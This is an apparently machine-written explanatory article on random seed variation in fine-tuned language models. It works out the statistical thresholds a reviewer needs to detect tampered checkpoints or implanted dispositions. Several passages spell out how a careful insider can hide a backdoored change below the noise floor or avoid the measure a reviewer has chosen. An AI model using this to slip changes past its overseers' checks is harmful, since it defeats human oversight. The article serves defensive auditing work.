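# Seed-to-seed variation in fine-tuned language models and the smallest behavioral change that checkpoint comparison can detect

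## What is compared, and where chance enters

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to teach it a task, a tone or a policy on what to refuse. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings still behave somewhat differently if their random seeds differ. A seed is the number that starts the random generators of a training or evaluation run, and so determines, for example, the order in which the model sees its examples. Anyone who compares checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at one point in training) to detect tampering has to distinguish its effects from this ordinary variation.

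Suppose a reviewer has two checkpoints of the same assistant. The older one refuses 81% of a set of harmful requests and the newer one refuses 78%, and the training records list the same data and settings for both. The three-point drop may come from random variation between training runs. It may also come from the test, if the reviewer collected only one answer per request and a few answers happened to come out differently. Or an employee might have secretly added a few hundred training examples that teach the model to comply with one kind of request. The reviewer cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing the noise floor, which is the range of differences between checkpoints when nobody has changed the training on purpose.

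### The stages of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has been trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It usually proceeds in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At any stage, a developer can save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

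Each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced, so a reviewer also has to hold the order of stages fixed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers from two demographic groups. The models exaggerated the imbalance between the groups much less when reinforcement learning came after DPO than when it came before. Replicate runs share the same data and settings and differ only in seed, so two checkpoints trained with the same stages in a different order are not replicates.

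### Chance in training

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights normally adds no new ones, so there are no starting values to draw at random. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, and replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged, and A starts at random values. On the first step, only B receives a nonzero gradient. That gradient depends on A, so A's random starting values determine the directions in which the model can first move.

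Data order matters in every kind of fine-tuning. Training updates the weights after each batch of examples, and each update is computed from the weights the previous one produced. The step size also changes during training, typically rising briefly and then shrinking, so an example moves the weights more in some positions than in others. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models with supervised training and DPO, and their fine-tuning seed controlled only the order of examples. The supervised stage alone went through a mixture of about 866,000 examples twice, in more than 13,000 updates, and reshuffling the data changes which examples go into practically every update.

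Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's internal activations at each training step to reduce overfitting. When a developer uses dropout, the seed also determines which activations are switched off. Chang and colleagues set the dropout rate to zero.

Which random choices a seed controls depends on the code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, with a seed that set both the random LoRA matrix and the data shuffle. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffle, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper notes this and calls its spread across runs a lower bound. A reviewer who used that spread as a noise floor might set it too low and flag checkpoints that differ only by chance.

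Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model generates its training material by random sampling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and pushes the model toward those that score better than the rest of the group. A different sample gives different answers to reinforce, and the differences can carry forward because the updated model generates the answers for the next update. Chance has less effect when the model already gives mostly the same answer to a prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the rewards then hardly differ and the training signal fades.

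The results in *SD-Search* (2026) do not establish its claim that reinforcement learning generally produces more seed-to-seed variation than supervised training. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.007 for the supervised method and 0.008 for each of the two reinforcement-learning methods, a difference too small to establish with five runs. *WinDOM* (2026), which trained models to locate items on a screen, repeated reinforcement learning three times from one byte-identical starting checkpoint. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across those runs, much less than it does across some supervised runs.

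The last source of chance in training is the order in which numbers are added, which can vary even when the seed is fixed. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the final digit. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds the partial results in an order that depends on the chip and the routine the software picks. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically repeats its matrix products exactly, while two generations of GPU may produce different results. Training is less repeatable. Chang and colleagues started three pretraining runs from the same weights with the same seed and code, two of them on the same machine. After one step, 93 to 96 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed, by a few parts in a million. They suspect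 the attention routine, which adds its gradients in no fixed order, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

In reinforcement learning, rounding can also enter in a second way. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) warns that this mismatch can destabilize training, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In these models, a tiny change in probability can send a token to a different sub-network.

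In fine-tuned language models, rounding seems to cause less variation than data shuffling. When Chang and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with its original seeds, refusal rates moved by at most 1.6 points on any of seven prompt sets, whereas changing only the DPO-stage seeds produced gaps of 2.8 to 7.6 points, though they made only one same-seed repeat. *The FID Lottery* (2026) used 24 same-seed retrainings of image generators and also found that the spread came from the intended random draws rather than numerical noise.

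The effects of starting weights and data order overlap, so they can't be measured separately and simply added. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models and found that the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the joint standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs and is imprecise, but either source alone evidently produced most of the spread. The sources also interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined each of ten sets of starting weights with each of ten data orders. How well a seed did was no guide to how its starting weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) or how its order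 did with other starting weights (0.02). Fixing one source therefore does not remove a known share of the noise. It is safer to measure the noise floor by varying everything that would differ between two independent runs.

### Why small differences grow

A rounding error of a few parts in a million matters because it grows during training. Each update depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights slightly changes the gradient and therefore the step. The next gradient is then computed from weights that differ even more.

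Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this with all other randomness removed. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, nudged the weights of one copy, and trained both copies onward with identical data order and arithmetic. To judge whether the copies ended in the same solution, they computed the loss barrier. For final weights θ and θ′ and loss ℓ, it is the largest value, over mixing shares α between 0 and 1, of

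ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

The barrier is how much worse a blend of the two networks performs than the networks themselves. It indicates whether the two copies ended training in the same valley of the loss (a barrier near zero) or in different ones (a high barrier).

In a small image classifier that started from random weights, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, a tenth the size of the initial weights, still separated the copies. The distance between copies did not grow exponentially, so the title's comparison with chaotic weather is loose.

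Fine-tuning is far more stable, by orders of magnitude in these experiments, because it starts from a trained network. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their pretraining runs started from random weights. Runs with the same seed were about 2% apart after 100 steps, and a complete rerun ended 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. When they repeated a fine-tuning run with the same seed, the two runs ended less than a fifth as far apart as two runs with different seeds.

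Longer pretraining does not always increase stability, though. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from early, middle and final pretraining checkpoints, and the final checkpoint gave the highest barriers on two of the tasks. They saw the same tendency in OLMo, a larger open model, on math problems. They suspect that the models had overfitted to their pretraining data.

None of this converts directly into percentage points of refusal rate, so a reviewer who finds that weights have changed still has to measure behavior. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two sets of weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models a second time with the same seeds but divided the work differently among GPUs. The weights changed about a quarter as much as they do with a new seed, yet on jailbreak prompts (harmful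 requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), the two versions of each model agreed as closely as two samples of answers from the same model.

A small difference can also grow from one training stage to the next. Chang and colleagues reproduced the supervised stage of a model from Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, and their copy matched the original's refusal rates to within 0.8 points on every prompt set. They then gave both models the same preference training with the same seed. On WildJailbreak, one of the jailbreak sets, the results differed by 4.2 points, although a reviewer who had checked only the supervised stage would have judged the two models equivalent.

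Pretraining also has random seeds, and they can matter more than the fine-tuning seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* used seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, for 98 models in total, and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models with different pretraining seeds over the course of pretraining. The predictions became more similar, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. The reviewer's two checkpoints share one pretraining run, which removes this source of variation. The noise floor is much higher when the models being compared are built on separately pretrained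 bases.

### Chance in testing

A finished checkpoint's score varies between evaluations, even though its weights are fixed. This variation is evaluation noise, and it adds to any variation from training.

The prompts are a sample from all the harmful requests a reviewer could have written, and the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. One of Chang and colleagues' models refused 91% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of mostly plain harmful questions, but 53% of the prompts in WildJailbreak. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts cancels the chance variation that affects both equally, but a sample that happens to include prompts on which only one checkpoint is weak can still skew the comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos stress that the error bar papers usually print covers only this sampling of test items, not the variation between training runs.

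Chance also enters when the model generates its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the testing software normally picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. For this reason, Chang and colleagues took 20 answers to every prompt. Greedy decoding avoids this random choice by always taking the most probable token. *WinDOM* ran one checkpoint this way three times on different GPUs and got 278 out of 510 correct each time. Identical scores are not guaranteed for other setups. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the batch size on a server changes with the number of other users, which changes the order in which numbers are added. In its tests of OpenAI's commercial service, outputs occasionally diverged at a small number of token positions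 even with fixed seeds. One changed token early in a long answer can change everything after it.

Comparing checkpoints also requires deciding which answers count as refusals. With tens of thousands of answers, another language model, the judge, usually does this. Chang and colleagues checked their judge, WildGuard, against their own labels. On jailbreak prompts it misclassified many refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of declining) at 53%, and the human labels lowered this to 28%. Such errors do limited harm to a comparison if they affect both checkpoints equally. But if one checkpoint has learned to phrase its refusals differently, the judge may report a three-point change even though the model declines exactly the same requests as before. Judge accuracy in the audit ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the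 model, but there were so few labels per model that the intervals overlap, and Chang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the spread.

### Tampering, and three questions to keep apart

The noise floor matters for security because insiders at a model's developer might secretly alter it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret modifications of AI systems, counts insiders among the main threats and poisoned fine-tuning data among the main routes. An implanted disposition is a tendency that someone deliberately trains into a model and hides from its other developers or users. It can range from a political slant to a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne regard a systematic slant as the least concerning case because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily, which is true when the slant is strong. Checkpoint comparison can detect an implanted disposition only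 if it shifts some measure by more than chance does, and a careful insider can aim to stay below that threshold. In the report's opening scenario, the attackers keep the rate of planted software flaws within the normal range for AI-written code.

The reviewer who found the three-point drop wants to know whether anything changed, whether the behavior changed more than chance allows, and whether the change was deliberate. The weights almost certainly changed, since even two runs with the same seed have different weights after the first step, and comparing the files would show it. Testing whether the behavior changed more than chance allows takes replicate runs, repeated tests and a threshold, and the result depends on how large the chance differences are and how many runs and prompts the reviewer can use. Scores can't show whether the change was deliberate, because a mislabeled data file or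 a well-meant new filter can shift refusals as much as sabotage can. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the tamper-proof logs and records of data origin that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

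## How variation sets the smallest detectable shift

A checkpoint's measured score has three parts:

score = recipe mean + run effect + evaluation noise

The recipe is the data and settings, and its mean is the average score over all the models it could produce with different seeds. The run effect is how far one run landed from that average. It stops changing when training ends, so every test of the checkpoint contains the same run effect, while the evaluation noise differs from test to test. The two are independent, so their variances add:

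s² = s_run² + s_eval²

Here s_run is the run-to-run standard deviation and s_eval is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise. A reviewer who trains several replicate runs and tests each once observes only the total standard deviation, s. Testing one checkpoint repeatedly gives s_eval, and then s_run² = s² − s_eval².

Either part can be larger. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested fixed checkpoints on competition mathematics under three sampling seeds each, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three independent training runs of its own method had a spread of 0.3 points. With numbers like these, the subtraction can give a negative result, which means only that the data can't distinguish s_run from zero.

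The reviewer from the opening example found that refusals fell from 81% to 78%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this reviewer reruns the older checkpoint's training recipe with new seeds. The replicate runs refuse 81% of requests on average, with s = 2 points. The test has 400 prompts, each answered once, and s_eval is 1 point, so s_run is √(4 − 1), or about 1.7 points.

### More testing reduces only the evaluation noise

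Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits evaluation noise into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the sampling of answers. For n independent prompts with K answers each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's expected score on a prompt (here, its probability of refusing) and σ² is the variance of a single answer around x. More prompts shrink both parts, and more answers per prompt shrink only the second. In Miller's worked case, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds.

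Giving both checkpoints the same prompts removes much of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. The variance of the difference falls by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' scores on a prompt and n is the number of prompts. The reduction is therefore larger when the models tend to refuse the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers a different set of problems once, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the 5% significance level. Using the same problems for both lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

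Neither method reduces the run effect. It comes from the checkpoint rather than the prompts, so subtracting scores prompt by prompt does not remove it. In the example, sampling 20 answers per prompt instead of one would cut s_eval from 1 point to 0.22, but it would cut s only from 2 points to 1.75, and no amount of testing would bring s below 1.7.

Greedy decoding removes the answer noise with less compute than sampling extra answers, but Miller advises against it. On a true/false test with single-token answers, greedy decoding turns a 0.55 probability of answering correctly into 1 and a 0.45 probability into 0. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which extra answers can't reduce. It can also change the average score.

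A reviewer can also underestimate s_eval by counting related answers as independent. Twenty answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of twenty prompts. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, some questions share a text passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this.

The worst mistake is to leave out the run effect. A reviewer might set the threshold by testing one checkpoint twice, because that requires no training. In the example, the difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 = 1.4 points, so 95% of differences lie within 2.8 points, and the reviewer would use that as the threshold. The three-point drop exceeds it and would raise an alarm. But the difference between two unaltered runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of √2 × 2 = 2.8 points, so about 33% of such pairs would also exceed the threshold.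 More testing makes this worse, because it lowers the threshold without reducing the run effect. With 20 answers per prompt, the threshold falls to 0.6 points, and about 80% of unaltered pairs would exceed it.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures how fine-tuning changes traits such as self-interest and willingness to answer harmful requests. His "no change" baseline compares two sets of samples from the same model. He reports a "minimum detectable drift" of 2.8 standard errors, which ranges from 2.5 to 23.3 points in his representative comparisons. It is smallest where a model gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, because answers that rarely vary add little noise. It is largest for a set of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases.

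These limits describe the smallest difference he can detect between two particular sets of weights, and do not include the variation that a new seed would add. Kaplan did repeat three of his fine-tunes with a second seed, and the results agreed within their intervals, but one repeat per condition is too little to estimate s_run well. Leaving out seed variation matters a lot for a difference of 3 points, but hardly at all for his largest drift, which was 43 points after training on entirely harmful medical advice.

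### A threshold for one suspect checkpoint

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare one unusual person with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person with synesthesia that links words and sounds to tastes, uses a modified t-test. The test treats the person as a sample of one and checks whether their score could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the controls' scores.

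For checkpoints, the controls are k replicate runs. The reviewer computes their mean and their standard deviation s, and flags the suspect if its score lies further from the mean than

t(k−1) × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root accounts for the suspect's own run effect and evaluation noise, and 1/k accounts for the error in the mean of the replicates. The factor t(k−1) is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, at the reviewer's chosen false-alarm rate. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because s is an estimate. *A taste for words and sounds* warns that z-scores, which treat the controls' spread as exactly known, exaggerate how unusual a single case is when there are fewer than 50 controls.

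At a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 5.0 times s with three replicates, 3.0 times s with five and 2.4 times s with ten. If s is 2 points, those thresholds are 9.9, 6.1 and 4.7 points. Even with unlimited replicates, the threshold would be 3.9 points, so the three-point drop is within the range expected from chance.

The reviewer doesn't have to separate s_run from s_eval for this, because s already includes both. But the reviewer must give the suspect and the replicates the same test, with the same prompts and number of answers. If the suspect gets a shorter test, its score has more noise than s allows for, and the false-alarm rate rises above 5%.

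With only one earlier checkpoint to compare against, k is 1, the root becomes √2, and s has to come from other runs. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models to compare tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. For overall scores, they require a difference of about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two replicate runs, which is 2√2 s, or about 2.8 s. For single languages, they use a much looser standard, calling a difference larger than seed variation if it exceeds one s. This may be acceptable for describing the size of a difference, but if run effects follow a normal distribution, a test using this standard would flag about 48% of unaltered models as changed.

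### From the threshold to the smallest detectable shift

The threshold limits false alarms, but a reviewer can't reliably detect a true shift of the same size. Suppose tampering lowers the refusal rate by 6.1 points, the threshold with five replicates. By chance, the measured drop will be smaller than 6.1 points about as often as it is larger, so the reviewer will flag the altered checkpoint only about half the time. Tampering is caught more often when the true shift exceeds the threshold.

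If the reviewer knows s exactly, the smallest shift that the test flags with 80% probability is

2.8 × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which sets the power. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time, so a shift that is 0.84 standard deviations above the detection threshold is missed 20% of the time. According to Kaplan, the smallest detectable shift is 1.16 times as large at 90% power and 1.29 times as large at 95%.

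With few replicates, the formula underestimates the smallest detectable shift because it ignores the uncertainty in s. The table compares its results with values that account for this uncertainty, for a true standard deviation of 2 points. The threshold column assumes that s is also 2 points.

| Replicate runs | Threshold (points) | Smallest detectable shift, s known (points) | Smallest detectable shift, s estimated (points) |
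|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| unlimited | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

For three replicates, the known-variance formula gives a detectable shift of 6.5 points, which is below the test's threshold. The test would flag a shift of that size only about 35% of the time, rather than the intended 80%. With ten or more replicates, the formula is accurate enough for planning.

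Adding replicates cannot lower the limit in the last row. It improves the estimates of the mean and of s, but the suspect is still a single run, and its own run effect can hide or mimic a shift. *The R package singcar*, which describes software for comparing single cases with small control groups, stresses that this design cannot control the rate of missed detections. In the example, the reviewer can't reliably detect a shift smaller than 5.6 points from one suspect checkpoint. An implanted disposition that affects one request in a hundred is well below that limit, because it moves the average by at most one point.

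A checkpoint that isn't flagged may therefore still have changed. Kaplan suggests stating how large a change could remain hidden by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the difference. For the three-point drop, with five replicates and s = 2, the confidence interval runs from a drop of 7.7 points to a rise of 1.7. The reviewer could then report that any change in the refusal rate is probably smaller than 7.7 points, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing changed.

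### Comparing two recipes

A reviewer who can train more models from the suspect's data isn't limited to one run. Suppose the records contain a data file that someone added between the two checkpoints. The reviewer can train several models with the file and several without it, and compare the two averages. The number of runs needed on each side is

n = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × s / D)²

D is the true difference between the recipe means that the reviewer wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of a single run's score, which the formula assumes is the same for both recipes. The false-alarm rate is α, and z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 1.96 for a two-sided rate of 5%. The probability of missing the difference is β, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The formula includes the factor 2 because both averages vary by chance.

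With s = 2 points, detecting a three-point shift with 80% power takes seven runs per side. A two-point shift takes 16, and a one-point shift takes 63, because halving the shift D quadruples the number of runs n. The formula treats s as known, so small experiments need a run or two more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula at 90% power for their Greek reasoning models but lacked the resources for the number of runs it gave.

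*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) illustrates the formula with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The difference between them was not statistically significant with five seeds per algorithm, but it was with ten (p = 0.0037), when the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454. By the formula, detecting a difference that large relative to the standard deviations takes about ten seeds per algorithm at 80% power.

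Miller has a formula of nearly the same form, but its n counts questions instead of training runs. In his example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions. A thousand prompts are therefore enough to show that two particular checkpoints differ by three points, if Miller's assumed variances hold, but not that the recipes differ. To show that, the reviewer in the example still needs seven runs on each side. Unlimited questions would reduce the calculated number to about 5.2, so the reviewer would still need at least six.

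Retraining also tests only what is in the records. If an insider edited the weights directly, or trained on a file missing from the records, a model retrained from those records won't contain the alteration. The reviewer then has only the suspect checkpoint, and the limit of 2.8 s applies again.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

All of these formulas depend on s, and a few runs estimate it poorly. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from

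s × √((k−1)/χ²_high) to s × √((k−1)/χ²_low)

where χ²_low and χ²_high are the points that cut off 2.5% at each end of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With five runs, the interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For an estimate of 2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. Ten runs narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, and three runs leave it at 0.5 to 6.3 times.

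The t-based threshold allows for this, but only on average. If many reviewers each trained their own five replicates and tested one unaltered checkpoint, about 5% of them would raise a false alarm. A single reviewer who uses the same five replicates for every later checkpoint may have a very different rate. If s is 2 while the true standard deviation is 5.7, about a third of unaltered checkpoints will exceed the threshold. If the true value is 1.2, the reviewer will raise almost no false alarms but will miss shifts they could have detected with a better estimate.

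The uncertainty is even larger when planning an experiment, because the required number of runs grows with s². *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of, say, ten seeds to estimate the spread before calculating how many runs are needed. If such a pilot gives s = 2, the estimate is seven runs per side to detect a three-point shift, but the number actually needed could be anywhere from 4 to 24. A pilot is still much better than guessing, and the reviewer can update the plan as more runs finish.

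Pooling runs from several similar recipes gives a better estimate of seed variation. Meister and colleagues repeated training for five of their 54 tokenizers and combined the five estimates of seed variation, weighting each by its degrees of freedom. Three replicates of each of five recipes would give 10 degrees of freedom, compared with 2 for a single recipe. This would lower the threshold for a suspect checkpoint with three replicates of its own recipe from 5.0 s to 2.6 s. But pooling assumes that seed variation is the same across the recipes, and three runs per recipe are too few to check that.

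Ai2's *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across runs with different seeds, after averaging the last few checkpoints of each run. Because repeatedly training large models is so expensive, the paper substitutes the spread of scores over the last checkpoints of a single run. The paper's announcement reports that the different kinds of training noise were highly correlated, which supports using the substitute for its intended purpose of ranking benchmarks by noisiness. But a detection threshold requires the actual size of s, and two highly correlated spreads can still differ in size. The last checkpoints of one run also share their starting weights and nearly all of their training history, so their spread could easily be smaller than the spread between runs.

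### Occasional failed runs

The formulas also assume that run effects follow a normal distribution. Training sometimes produces a run much worse than the others, and a small set of replicates may not include one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one run in ten fails and refuses 10 points less than the rest, which vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Five replicates contain no failed run 59% of the time. The reviewer then sets a threshold of about 6 points and flags most later failed runs, so the false-alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%. In the other 41% of cases, the replicates include at least one failed run. A single one raises s to about 4.9 points and the threshold to about 15, so the reviewer will miss most tampering.

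Removing the failed run from the replicates is justified only if the reviewer would also excuse a suspect checkpoint that failed in the same way, and an insider could exploit that excuse. It is safer to identify failed runs by signs unrelated to the behavior under test, such as a jump in the training loss, and to apply the same rule to every run. If the suspect checkpoint fails this check, the reviewer draws no conclusion about it, and the developer can retrain it.

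A reviewer can also drop the normal assumption and flag the suspect only if it scores higher or lower than every replicate. If the suspect is an ordinary run, each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, and likewise the lowest. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/(k + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. Reaching 5% takes 39 replicates, or 19 if the reviewer looks only for a drop. With five replicates, the rate is 33%. The threshold of 3.0 s reaches 5% with five replicates only by assuming that the tails of the distribution are normal, which five runs are too few to check.

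### Testing many measures at once

A reviewer usually checks more than refusals. With 50 measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unaltered checkpoint triggers 2.5 false alarms on average. If the measures are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. But measures of the same checkpoint usually overlap, as when two prompt sets both test caution. Overlap leaves the average at 2.5 but makes false alarms cluster, so several alarms at once are weaker evidence of tampering than they would be if the measures were independent.

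The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of measures. With 50 measures, each has a rate of 0.1%, and the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%. The correction reduces sensitivity, especially when there are few replicates, because small samples give especially little information about very rare chance differences. For s = 2 points, the threshold rises from 3.9 to 6.6 points with unlimited replicates, from 4.7 to 10.0 with ten, and from 6.1 to 18.9 with five.

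Two other corrections recover some of this loss. Both start from the p-value of each measure, the probability that an unaltered checkpoint would differ by at least as much as the suspect does. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags the measures before it. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false alarm as strictly as Bonferroni does and never flags fewer measures. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Meister and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false alarms among the measures it flags. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/50, and flags every measure up to that rank.

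If tampering shifts ten of the 50 measures, Benjamini-Hochberg can flag all ten at p-values up to 0.01. With ten replicates and s = 2, the smallest detectable shift is then 6.8 points, instead of 10.0 under Bonferroni. But a hidden disposition may affect only one measure, and its p-value would then have to be about as small as Bonferroni requires. The procedure therefore helps most with broad changes, which are also easier to notice without it.

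A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the reviewer made, including those that looked uninteresting. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore runs all pairwise comparisons and applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to the whole set, so users can't correct for only the results they want to report. Testing repeatedly as answers come in and stopping at the first alarm also inflates the false-alarm rate, unless the reviewer uses a sequential test.

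Choosing one main measure before looking at any results avoids the correction for that measure. In the example with ten replicates, the reviewer could keep the threshold of 4.7 points for refusals and apply the corrected threshold of 10.0 to the other measures, which would slightly raise the overall false-alarm rate. This works well when the reviewer has a specific suspicion, such as one prompted by a leaked message about weakening refusals. But an insider who knows which measure the reviewer has chosen can avoid shifting it.

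## Repeated tests of one unchanged model

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured evaluation noise in refusals by testing four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped among the five answers at each temperature, and among all 20.

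| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Flips generally become more common as the temperature rises, but Qwen 3's flip rate barely changes above a temperature of 0.3. Flip rates also depend on the number of answers per prompt, which makes them hard to compare between studies. A prompt that the model complies with 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five answers and a 64% chance in 20.

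Many of the flips are mild. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Flips are also concentrated in ambiguous subjects. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were that unstable. These groups are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts into subjects by keyword.

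### Why the average barely moves

SORRY-Bench is a set of 440 unsafe requests, and one of four test sets that Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, combined. Suppose a model answers each of the 440 prompts once and refuses prompt i with probability p_i. If the answers are independent, the variance of the refusal rate over repeated tests is

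Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

where n is the number of prompts. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the standard deviation is at most √(1/(4 × 440)), or 2.4 percentage points.

The noise reaches this ceiling only if the model has a 50% chance of refusing each prompt. A model that always refuses half the prompts and always answers the other half also has an average refusal rate of 50%, but it has no noise. If the refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's worked case, the standard deviation is 1.9 points.

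Many prompts can flip between refusal and compliance while the average refusal rate barely changes, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model refuses 110 of the 440 prompts half the time and never varies on the rest. Over five tests, about 103 prompts will flip at least once. That is 23% of the set, close to Llama's rate at temperature 1. Between any two tests, about 55 prompts will flip, roughly half in each direction. The net change has a standard deviation of √55, or 7.4 prompts, which is 1.7 points of the refusal rate. The refusal rate in a single test has a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

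Larsen doesn't report how much the overall refusal rate varied between seeds, but the published figures allow an estimate. For Llama at temperature 1, an average of 92.6% of the answers to a prompt had that prompt's most common label. Together with the flip rate, this implies that the refusal rate over all 876 prompts had a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 percentage points.

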